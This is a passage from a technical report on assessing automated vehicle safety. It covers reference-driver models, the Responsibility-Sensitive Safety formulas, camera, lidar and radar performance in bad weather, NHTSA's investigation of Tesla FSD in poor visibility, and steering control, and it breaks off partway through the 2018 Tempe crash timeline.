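The comparison also leaves out how the car got into each conflict. NIEON starts at the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen, so the study measures only the reaction. Suppose a careful driver gets into 100 conflicts and avoids a crash in 62.5 percent of them, which leaves about 38 crashes. A system that avoids a crash in 75 percent of its conflicts but gets into 200 of them has 50 crashes, so it drives worse despite reacting better. Waymo has some evidence that its own system doesn't have this problem. In an earlier simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, the system replaced the driver who had caused each crash, and none of the crashes occurred.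 But those crashes were caused by human mistakes, such as running a red light, and replaying them cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

Waymo (2026) announced in June that it now uses its newer model, ReD (short for "Reference Driver"), to assess how well its system avoids crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is based on a theory from neuroscience that people act to minimise surprise. The simulated driver continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend and chooses its manoeuvre accordingly. This should make its reactions more realistic across different kinds of conflict, but somebody still has to decide how competent the simulated driver should be.

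### Reference drivers or rules of behaviour

The UN's new rules don't prescribe a model driver, so during 2026 the countries working on the guidance had to settle what "competent and careful" would mean without one. In May the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal allowed two kinds of approach, one based on a reference driver and one based on behaviour.

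In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer shows that its system does at least as well as a modelled or measured human in the same situation. This gives a clear result, but only for situations that somebody has modelled. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer shows that the system drives as a careful person should, for example by slowing down where a parked van hides the pavement. This covers the driving before a conflict, which the NIEON comparison leaves out, but it doesn't show that good behaviour leads to fewer injuries.

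Under a fuller wording of the guidance, also summarised by UNECE, neither approach is presumed better, manufacturers may combine them, and data on human drivers should be selected and interpreted with care. The UN's vehicle forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

This flexibility suits a rule that has to cover both motorway pilots and city taxis, but it also lets two manufacturers claim to match a careful driver while defining that driver quite differently. The two models in Regulation No. 157 already differ by about a second in when they typically brake for a cut-in, so an approval authority will have to examine the manufacturer's choice of driver as closely as the test results.

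### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The most fully developed set of behavioural rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They expected society to demand that machines drive far more safely than people, with perhaps one death per billion hours of driving instead of one per million, and thought it impractical to demonstrate such a rate by driving. They proposed instead to prove mathematically that a car following certain rules never causes a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

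"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from five common-sense rules. A driver shouldn't hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, should be careful where the view is limited, and shouldn't insist on right of way when others fail to give it. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so.

For the first of these, the mathematical version gives a minimum following distance:

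d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2c

- **d** is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, in metres. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- **v** is the speed of the car behind, and **w** is the speed of the car in front.
- **ρ** (rho) is the response time of the car behind.
- **a** is the most that the car behind might accelerate during its response time.
- **b** is the least braking that the car behind will apply after that.
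- **c** is the hardest braking expected from the car in front.

The first three terms are the distance the car behind needs to stop if it is accelerating when the car in front brakes. The last term is the distance the car in front takes to stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The car behind accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, then brakes at b = 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at c = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 12.75 m while responding, reaching 26 m/s, and then 26² ÷ (2 × 4) = 84.5 m while braking. The car in front stops in 25² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 39.1 m. The minimum gap is therefore 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 m, which takes 2.3 seconds to cover at 25 m/s.

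If the gap falls below this, the car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof proceeds from one safe moment to the next. A crash can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the required braking then prevents contact until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked version of the proof for motion along the lane.

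### The sideways rule

Steering needs a second distance, measured across the road. For each of two neighbouring cars, RSS calculates how far it could still move towards the other:

s = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² ÷ 2b

Here u is the car's sideways speed towards its neighbour, and a and b are now sideways acceleration and sideways braking. The gap between the cars must be at least the sum of the two cars' values of s, plus a small margin μ (mu) because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

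With illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 0.2 m/s², b = 0.8 m/s² and μ = 0.1 m, a car moving sideways toward one that is holding its lane needs a gap of 0.63 m at 0.5 m/s and 1.41 m at 1 m/s. Two cars 1.9 m wide, centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes, are 1.6 m apart. A car that starts a lane change at 1 m/s without noticing its neighbour therefore breaks the rule after moving about 20 cm.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the gap between two cars is too short both lengthwise and sideways, and the car's duty depends on which became too short last. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways gap is already too short, so the car behind has to brake if it gets too close. When two cars are side by side, whichever is drifting has to steer to stop the drift. If the other driver fails to respond, the automated car must brake or swerve to avoid the crash, provided this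 doesn't break its duties towards a third vehicle. RSS can therefore require a swerve, which the model drivers in Regulation No. 157 never make.

### What the proof leaves open

The required gap depends heavily on the parameters. If the car behind is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 58 m to 16 m. If the car in front is assumed to stop instantly, the gap grows from 58 m to 97 m. If the gap stays at 58 m but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the guarantee no longer holds, and a following car that does only the minimum RSS requires would hit the car in front at about 28 km/h.

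Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads, because the parameters express what road users may reasonably expect of each other. This is a good but incomplete reply. A regulator can debate a published braking figure more easily than the learned behaviour of a neural network. But choosing c means deciding how unlikely a hard stop must be before a car may ignore it, and the proof does not show how to decide that.

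The proof also assumes that all positions and speeds are known. Suppose the automated car is passing the parked van at 30 km/h, and its software estimates an oncoming car's speed at 50 km/h when it is really 70. For cars heading towards each other, RSS adds the two stopping distances. If the automated car would brake at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², with the other values as before, the required gap is 59 m at the estimated speed and 95 m at the real one. At a gap of 80 m, the software would calculate that the car satisfied the rule when it was already in danger.

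Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by dealing with perception separately, using at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object. If each fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. A developer could then check each subsystem with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The weak point is the assumption that the failures are unrelated, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites later work that builds uncertain perception into the rules themselves.

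Caution can also hold up other traffic. With 58 m gaps and cars 4.8 m long, a lane at 90 km/h carries about 1,400 cars an hour, while a busy motorway lane carries around 2,000. Human drivers will also move into a gap that size, forcing the automated car to drop back again. Mobileye's researchers designed for this from the start. They allowed a careful car to make others slow down, because otherwise it could hardly ever change lanes in dense traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up, keeps agile driving as a goal and extends the approach to driver assistance, with guarantees that hold when everyone follows the rules.

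Better brakes also shorten the gap, to 30 m if the car can rely on braking at 6 m/s², and the lane can then carry about 2,600 cars an hour. But a car that follows more closely has to brake harder when something goes wrong, and the human driver behind it may not stop in time. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for that collision, but the injuries still count when assessing whether there is a positive risk balance, whoever is to blame.

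## Checking what cameras and lidar can see in bad conditions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works only if the car has the correct positions and speeds of other road users, and in fog or low sun the sensors may supply them late, wrongly or not at all. A developer therefore has to find out how far away each sensor can detect a car or a pedestrian in all the conditions the car is meant to drive in, and how the car will detect when that distance shrinks.

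### What each sensor measures

A camera focuses light onto a chip with several million light-sensitive cells, or pixels, and records how much light each one receives during a short exposure. Filters over the pixels separate the colours, so the camera is the only one of the three main sensors that can read a traffic light or tell a brake light from a reflector. It is also the best at finding painted lane lines. At 32 pixels per degree, a 15 cm lane line 80 m ahead is between three and four pixels wide.

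A single camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it. One clue is where an object touches the road. If the camera sits 1.4 m above a flat road, a car 80 m ahead meets the road one degree below the horizon. If a bump pitches the camera by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the same car can seem to be 89 m away. Neural networks also use other clues, such as apparent size and motion, and usually estimate distance more accurately.

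Lidar measures distance directly by timing the echo of an infrared pulse. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse takes 533 nanoseconds to reach an object 80 m away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by only 15 cm. Pulses sent in many directions produce a cloud of points that traces the shape of a kerb or a van. If the pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, the points are 14 cm apart at 80 m. A planner needs these distance measurements to keep one metre of clearance. Lidar can pick out lane paint at short range because paint reflects more light than asphalt, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

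Car radars time the echoes of radio waves about 4 mm long. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, so radar measures closing speed directly, while a camera or an ordinary lidar has to compare successive measurements. A radar could have corrected the misjudged speed of the oncoming car in the parked-van example. Radar measures direction less precisely than cameras or lidar. A beam one degree wide covers 1.4 m at 80 m, so it may not show whether a stopped car is in the lane or on the hard shoulder. Radar also can't detect painted road markings. Newer "4D" radars also measure height and produce a sharper picture, but it is still much coarser than lidar's.

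### What weather, light and dirt do to the signals

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur parts of the image; wet asphalt mirrors lights and hides lane lines | Some pulses return from drops; a wet road reflects others away from the car | Small loss except in very heavy rain |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Light weakens on the way out and back; droplets return echoes of their own | Almost no loss |
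| Snow | Flakes hide objects; lying snow covers lane lines | Flakes produce false points; lying snow changes the shape of the road edge | Small loss in dry snow; slush on the cover can block the signal |
| Spray | The vehicle ahead fades or disappears | The cloud can resemble a solid object | Small loss |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the image | More background noise and a somewhat shorter range | No loss |
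| Darkness | Noise and motion blur outside the headlights | No loss | No loss |
| Dirt | Part of the view is blurred or missing | The pulse weakens twice at the same dirty cover | No loss from thin dirt; thick wet mud absorbs the waves |

Radar works well in fog because its waves are several hundred times longer than a droplet is wide. Light waves are much shorter than the droplets, which scatter them in all directions.

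Rain impairs sensors more by wetting the road and the lens than by weakening light in the air. According to a formula that engineers use for optical communication links, rain of 10 mm an hour, the limit for the imaginary taxi service, weakens light by about 5 decibels per kilometre, so a camera keeps roughly nine tenths of its contrast at 80 m. On a wet road at night, however, lane lines may be hard to find among the long, bright reflections of headlights, and software can mistake a reflection for a line. When snow covers the road, human drivers follow the tyre tracks, which often don't match the lanes, so a car that uses a map to find the exact centre of its lane may be driving where nobody expects it.

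Low sun saturates the camera pixels around its image, and light scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen brightens the rest of the picture and lowers its contrast. Better processing can recover faint differences that the camera recorded, but not detail lost in saturated pixels. Lidar mostly avoids the problem by filtering out light that doesn't match the wavelength of its own pulses.

### A stopped car in fog

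Suppose an automated car is driving at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when a stopped car comes into range. It takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs:

27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 13.9 + 64.3 ≈ 78 m

There is fog, with visibility of 100 m. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a black object keeps 5 percent of its contrast against the background. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, and the rate, which is called extinction, works out at about 0.03 per metre here. At 80 m, just beyond the stopping distance, a camera is left with this share of the object's contrast:

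e^(−0.03 × 80) = e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent

The lidar's light has to cross the fog twice, a total of 160 m. Compared with the echo from the same object in clear air, what remains is:

e^(−0.03 × 160) = e^(−4.8) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percent

The two percentages do not show that the camera works eleven times better, because they measure different things and each sensor needs a different minimum. Suppose the lidar can just detect a dark object, one that reflects 10 percent of the light, at 200 m in clear air. Even without fog, an echo weakens with the square of the distance, so at 80 m the clear-air echo is about six times as strong as the lidar needs. Fog cuts it to about a twentieth of what the lidar needs, and the lidar does not detect the object until the object is about 48 m away. A white van that reflects 80 percent of the light becomes detectable at about 70 m. To stop in time for the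 dark object, a car that relied on this lidar would have to slow to 76 km/h.

Most objects leave the camera with less than 9 percent contrast, because few are black. A grey car that starts with 40 percent contrast has less than 4 percent left. Software can sometimes detect such a faint shape by combining many pixels, but image noise can still hide it.

The calculation assumes that the fog is even, although real fog comes in banks, and that the road is dry enough for braking at 6 m/s². It leaves out echoes from the fog itself. The half-second response time also has to include any wait for a second or third image to confirm the detection.

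At night, light from the car's own headlights crosses the fog twice before it reaches the camera, as lidar's light does before it returns to the sensor, and droplets scatter some of the headlight beam straight back into the lens. Both sensors therefore suffer the same two-way loss when the object is unlit. Light from another car's rear lights crosses the fog only once, so a camera may detect that car well before lidar detects its bodywork. In clear air, lidar has the advantage in darkness and against a low sun. A developer who tests only in fog, or only at night, could therefore pick the wrong sensor for the route.

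### Measured losses

The light returning from each lidar pulse forms a curve over time, but ordinary lidars usually report only its two or three strongest peaks. Fog droplets near the lidar can produce stronger peaks than an object behind them, so the object's echo can be lost. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They parked up to three cars 10 to 20 m from a lidar that stores the whole curve, blew artificial fog in between and recorded 7,527 frames. In the densest fog, which typically cut the cars' echoes to less than 40 percent of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9 percent of the rays that should have hit an object, and among the two strongest for 25.5 percent.

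Even after losing two thirds of its returns, the lidar can still outline a nearby car clearly if the software can separate the remaining returns from the fog. With this sensor's pulse spacing, a car 15 m away intercepts nearly 8,000 rays. At 80 m the same car intercepts fewer than 300, so losing two thirds of them matters much more. The experiment doesn't reach that distance, and fog from a machine in a car park is patchier than most natural fog. It does show that some of the missing information is still in the curve, but keeping the curve means handling a lot of data, since one frame from this sensor contains over 140 million values.

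Adding another sensor doesn't always help. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing systems that detect cars with lidar and radar. They used K-Radar, a set of recordings that includes rain, fog and snow. Snow, rain or fog covered part of the camera's view in 28 of the 58 sequences and all of it in another nine. The camera improved detection in good weather, but in bad weather it helped only a little and sometimes made the results worse, because the software kept using the spoiled parts of the image.

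They addressed this by estimating how reliable each part of the image is. During training, the software compares each patch of the camera image with lidar and radar data for the same spot, and learns to recognise what patches look like when they don't match. Once trained, it reduces the influence of unreliable patches to as little as a fifth. This raised average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections, by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. On K-Radar, the researchers scored only the detection of ordinary cars, up to 72 m ahead and 6.4 m to either side.

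Fair comparisons are difficult in real fog because the same traffic never occurs twice. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Prashant W., 2026) therefore simulated about 660 scenes, each in clear air and at three fog densities. Adding radar to camera and lidar improved results at every density, but this is limited support for radar because the simulation applies fog to the camera and lidar and leaves radar largely unaffected. Standard measures of how well software had removed fog from an image poorly predicted whether the cleaned image helped detection. An engineer who judges such software by how clear the images look may therefore choose the wrong one.

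A developer still can't tell from these results where to set the limits of the operating conditions. A common approach is to increase the fog until detection fails, then do the same with rain. As *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out, these two limits don't show which mixtures of fog and rain the detector can handle. A car might cope with visibility of 150 m or 10 mm of rain an hour separately, yet fail when both occur at dusk. The limits may also shift if the engineers move the camera.

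### Combining the sensors

Engineers call combining sensor data *fusion* and distinguish three kinds by when it happens. Early fusion joins the measurements before software identifies objects, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel. It keeps the most information but needs precise alignment. If a camera points 0.2 degrees away from where the software assumes, the colours are misplaced by 28 cm at a distance of 80 m. If the camera and lidar measurements are 50 milliseconds apart, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves 1.4 m between them.

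In middle fusion, a neural network processes each sensor's data into learned features, usually arranged on an overhead map of the road. Another network combines these features and identifies objects. Park and colleagues used middle fusion. It tolerates small misalignments better, but the combined features have no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot easily tell which sensor caused a mistake.

Late fusion compares lists of objects that each sensor's software has produced separately. An engineer can test each list on its own, and the camera's list is still usable if the lidar fails. But the software may discard faint evidence before the comparison. Suppose the odds that a stopped car lies ahead are 1 to 100, and the camera picks up a faint signal that is ten times as likely if the car is there as if it isn't. That signal alone raises the probability to 9 percent, which the camera's software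 might discard. An equally strong signal from the lidar would raise it to 50 percent, and one from the radar to 91 percent, which is enough for the car to brake, but late fusion could discard all three signals. As with Mobileye's separate sensing subsystems, multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the sensors' errors are unrelated, and in fog they are related.

The decision is harder when the lidar shows something solid in the lane and the camera shows an empty road. The lidar may be picking up steam from a drain, or the camera may be missing a grey trailer against a grey sky. Suppose each sensor misses 2 percent of obstacles, independently of the other. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.04 percent of obstacles but brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses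 about 4 percent of obstacles.

No fixed rule avoids this trade-off, but the car can adapt to the conditions. In low sun it can give the lidar more weight, and in spray it can check whether the radar also detects something. It can also start to slow down while it collects more measurements. Braking gently for a cloud of steam does little harm, but swerving around it into the next lane could cause a crash, so the planner should require stronger evidence before it steers. Even if the camera and lidar both show an empty road in thick fog, there may be something on it that neither can detect.

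An attacker may also blind the sensors, feed them false signals or alter what they observe. Comparing different kinds of sensors helps because an attacker has to deceive them all consistently. Checking whether objects move in physically possible ways also helps. As with a sensor covered in mud, the safest response is for the car to stop relying on the affected sensor and slow down or stop. An attacker may still force the car to stop, so developers also have to consider where it would come to rest.

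### How a car can detect its own blindness

The taxi service's rule that cars stop when visibility falls below 150 m "from any cause" requires them to measure visibility. To do this, a car needs to look for something it knows is there, because a sensor gives much the same result for a clear, empty road as for one hidden by fog. The road surface is always present, so if the lidar usually gets echoes from it out to 60 m but now gets none beyond 25 m, something is wrong. A map adds signs and bridges that the car can check for. If the camera normally finds a certain sign at 120 m but today finds it at 50 m, visibility has dropped. A patch of dirt on the lens is easier to recognise because it stays in the same part of the image while the road moves past.

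Developers also train neural networks to recognise glare and fog in images. Such a network can miss a kind of glare that was rare in its training data. If it uses images from the camera it monitors, a single cause can make both the network and the camera fail, so there is reason to check the camera with another kind of sensor.

The system must detect poor visibility early enough for the car to slow down, and the time available depends on who is driving. At Levels 3 and 4 the system has to slow the car until it can stop within the distance it can observe. At Level 2 it may have to warn the driver. Suppose the software takes a second to recognise the fog and half a second to sound the alert, and the driver takes two seconds to look up and brake. At 100 km/h the car covers 97 m in those 3.5 seconds and another 64 m under braking, 161 m in all. If visibility is 100 m, the alert has to come when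 the car enters the fog, because waiting until an obstacle appears would be too late. The alert is meant for inattentive drivers, since attentive ones will notice the fog themselves.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Nearly all developers use cameras, but they disagree about whether a car also needs lidar and radar. Tesla is the best-known company to argue that it doesn't. It began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and according to InsideEVs, Tesla's later software also switched off the radar in older cars.

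There is a serious case for using only cameras. Roads are designed for human sight, with painted lines, coloured signals and written signs, so every automated car needs excellent camera software whatever other sensors it carries. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which then supply training data from rare situations. A moderately good system in all of those cars might also prevent more injuries than a better one in a few thousand taxis. A car with one kind of sensor also avoids having to resolve conflicts between radar and camera readings. In fog it can slow down, as a careful driver would, until it can stop within the distance it can see. This makes the trip longer but no less safe, provided the car measures that distance correctly.

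Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made part of this argument. He wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that adding radar would make the car less safe. Park and colleagues found that adding a sensor can make detection worse, although in their experiment the added sensor that did so was a camera.

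Those who favour several sensors point to the differences in the table above. Low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar, and a coating of slush can block the radar while the camera still works. Lidar also measures the distance to objects that the camera software was not trained on and cannot identify. Slowing down works well when fog thickens gradually, but a car that rounds a bend into low sun with another car close behind can lose most of its camera view within a second. The radar continues to detect the vehicle ahead while the camera recovers or the car slows.

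The two sides disagree less than their public statements suggest. In the same messages, Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether fusion software can use the extra sensor when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. Park and colleagues' results suggest that it can learn to. The argument for several kinds of sensor is stronger for a car with nobody at the wheel, because no human can take over during a second of glare. A camera-only design is defensible for driver assistance as long as the system detects when its cameras cannot see and the driver is ready to take over.

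### The US investigation of Tesla

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, meets the first of those two conditions. FSD is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, and it covers an estimated 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and in another someone was injured.

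The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and the next day began updating its degradation detection, the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

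NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed during the first stage, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. The company also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA added six more recent incidents for analysis.

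On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused the system to miss more real hazards. The agency thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening.

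One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess because neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published it.

Tesla has made only part of its position public. In April 2025 it said that "direct photon counting", a new way of reading the cameras, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, noted that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Topka asked how this fits with public statements about reducing the need for driver attention. The July letter lists more such statements,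 including one by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Most of the technical evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the update works. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could use its answers to improve their own vehicles and that others could use them to damage its brand. At least one later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

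Nine crashes are also too few to show whether FSD is more dangerous in poor visibility than an unassisted driver, because that would require the distance driven in such conditions with and without it. The monthly mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by driving mode but not by weather. The crashes are still strong evidence of a weakness in the warnings, but weaker evidence that radar is needed, since a camera-only car that had recognised the glare earlier and slowed down might also have avoided them.

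Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". By 5 December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

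## Checking how the system turns what it sees into steering

A car can detect everything around it and still steer into a barrier. To turn detections into a steering angle, the software has to work out how each object is moving, where the car is, which lane it should follow and what path to take. It can get any of these wrong in clear daylight with every sensor working, as it did in the parked-van example when it misjudged the speed of an oncoming car.

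### From detections to a path

A detector identifies what is around the car at one instant, and *tracking* software links these detections over time. About ten times a second, it predicts where each known object should be, matches the new detections to those predictions, and moves each estimate part of the way towards the new measurement. The most common method, the Kalman filter, uses the expected errors of the prediction and the sensor to calculate how far to move the estimate.

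Tracking software has to estimate speed from successive positions when it relies on cameras and ordinary lidars, because these sensors don't measure speed directly. Suppose each measured position of a pedestrian is typically off by 20 cm. Two positions a tenth of a second apart then give a speed with a typical error of 2.8 m/s, twice walking pace, which is too large to distinguish walking from standing still. Fitting a line through eleven positions over one second reduces the error to about 0.2 m/s.

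The car locates itself by matching lidar points or camera landmarks to its map. An error of just one degree in its estimated heading shifts everything 50 m ahead sideways by almost 90 cm on the map, enough to move a pedestrian from the pavement into the road.

To estimate the lane, software combines painted lines, kerbs, the map and sometimes the tracks of other cars. It often fits a curve to the lane centre:

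y = y₀ + θx + ½κx²

Here y is the sideways position of the lane centre at a distance x ahead, y₀ is its position beside the car, θ (theta) is the angle between lane and car in radians, and κ (kappa) is the curvature, one divided by the bend's radius. If the software mistakes a bend of 500 m radius for a straight road, the error in y is 40 cm at 20 m ahead and 3.6 m, a lane width, at 60 m.

Prediction software usually gives several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each, because a cyclist behind a parked van may stop or swing out. If the planner used only the most likely path, it would treat a pedestrian with a 20 percent chance of stepping into the road as certain to stay on the pavement.

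A typical planner generates many candidate paths and rejects those that leave the road or pass too close to a predicted position. It scores the rest for clearance, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. The weights determine which consideration takes priority when two conflict, so an assessor needs to examine them as closely as the detector. The planner also needs to switch paths only when the new one scores clearly better. Otherwise, if passing an obstacle on the left scores almost the same as passing on the right, the planner may switch sides several times and steer at the obstacle.

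### From a path to a wheel angle

One of the simplest rules for following a path is *pure pursuit*. The software picks a target point on the path some distance ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads to it:

δ = arctan(2L sin α ÷ d)

- **δ** (delta) is the angle of the front wheels.
- **L** is the wheelbase.
- **d** is the distance from the rear axle to the target point.
- **α** (alpha) is the angle between the car's heading and the line to that point.

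Suppose the wheelbase is 2.9 m and the target point is 20 m away, 1 m to the left of straight ahead. Then sin α is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, and the front wheels turn by arctan(0.0145), or about 0.8 degrees. If the target point is 10 m away and still 1 m to the left, the front wheels turn by 3.3 degrees.

The target distance d is therefore a compromise. A short distance makes the car correct sharply, and any delay can then make it weave. At 100 km/h, the car travels 5.6 m during a 0.2-second delay between measurement and wheel movement, which is more than half of a 10 m target distance. A long distance makes the steering smoother but causes the car to cut corners. If a bend of 50 m radius begins 10 m ahead, a target point 20 m along the road is about 1 m to the side, so the car starts turning before it reaches the bend. Developers usually make d grow with speed, and testers check for weaving and corner-cutting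 across the whole speed range.

*Model predictive control* uses a mathematical model of the car to simulate the next few seconds under different sequences of steering commands. In outline, it looks for the sequence that minimises this sum over all the future time steps:

Σ (q e² + r c²)

At each step, e is the distance from the path and c is the change in wheel angle. The weights q and r balance accuracy against smoothness. The search covers only command sequences that stay within set limits, such as limits on sideways acceleration or how fast the wheel angle can change. The controller carries out the first command, measures where the car is, and repeats the search.

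Unlike predictive control, pure pursuit has no such limits built in, so another part of the software has to impose them. But predictive control depends on the accuracy of its model, and a model that assumes dry asphalt will overestimate the grip on an icy road. The search for a sequence of steering commands also has to finish on time. An assessor should ask for the slowest cycle time as well as the average, and for what the controller does when no sequence satisfies all the limits.

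### Following the wrong branch of a fork

Suppose a motorway lane forks into two branches that diverge by 3 degrees, and a car at 100 km/h follows the wrong one. After 1.5 seconds it has travelled 41.7 m and is 41.7 × sin 3° ≈ 2.2 m to the side of where it should be. A car 1.9 m wide that started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane begins to cross the line after 0.55 seconds. The error measured by the controller stays close to zero throughout, because it is the car's distance from the path the controller was given.

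Where a lane splits in two, the software has to choose a branch while the evidence is weak, because the branches are only half a metre apart 10 m after the split. Averaging the two paths would be worse than picking either, because the average leads into the wedge between them. The wedge can look like a lane, because after 67 m it is 3.5 m wide and has a painted line on each side.

### What the failures look like in the logs

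| Failure | What happens | What an investigator finds in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The software doesn't detect an object or discards a weak detection | The object appears in the raw sensor data but not in the object list |
| Phantom object | The software reports something that isn't there | An object with no support in the other sensors' data, often followed by sudden braking or a swerve |
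| Unstable classification | The label of an object keeps changing | A string of labels for one object, with jumps in its estimated speed |
| Wrong lane | The car follows the wrong lines or misplaces itself on the map | Accurate path following, but a growing distance from the correct lane |
| Wrong prediction | Another road user does something the software didn't expect | Predicted positions that differ from those measured a second or two later |
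| Rule misread | The software applies the wrong rule, or the right one incorrectly | Correct objects and positions, but a path that a sign, a signal or the law forbids |
| Delay | The right decision comes too late | Old measurements behind new commands, or wheels that lag behind the commanded angle |

Missed objects are the hardest errors to find afterwards. If the car stores only its list of detected objects, the record looks the same whether the system missed a pedestrian or the road was empty, so investigators need the raw images and lidar points. Wrong predictions are much easier to find, because the developer can compare every prediction with what happened next, without waiting for a crash.

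When a driving system applies a traffic rule incorrectly, its log can look normal until someone compares it with the law. For example, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but moved off again while the buses' lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Real crashes often combine several of these failures. Two fatal crashes in March 2018, five days apart, remain among the best documented.

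### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 in the evening, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system still under development, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had working street lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

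| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
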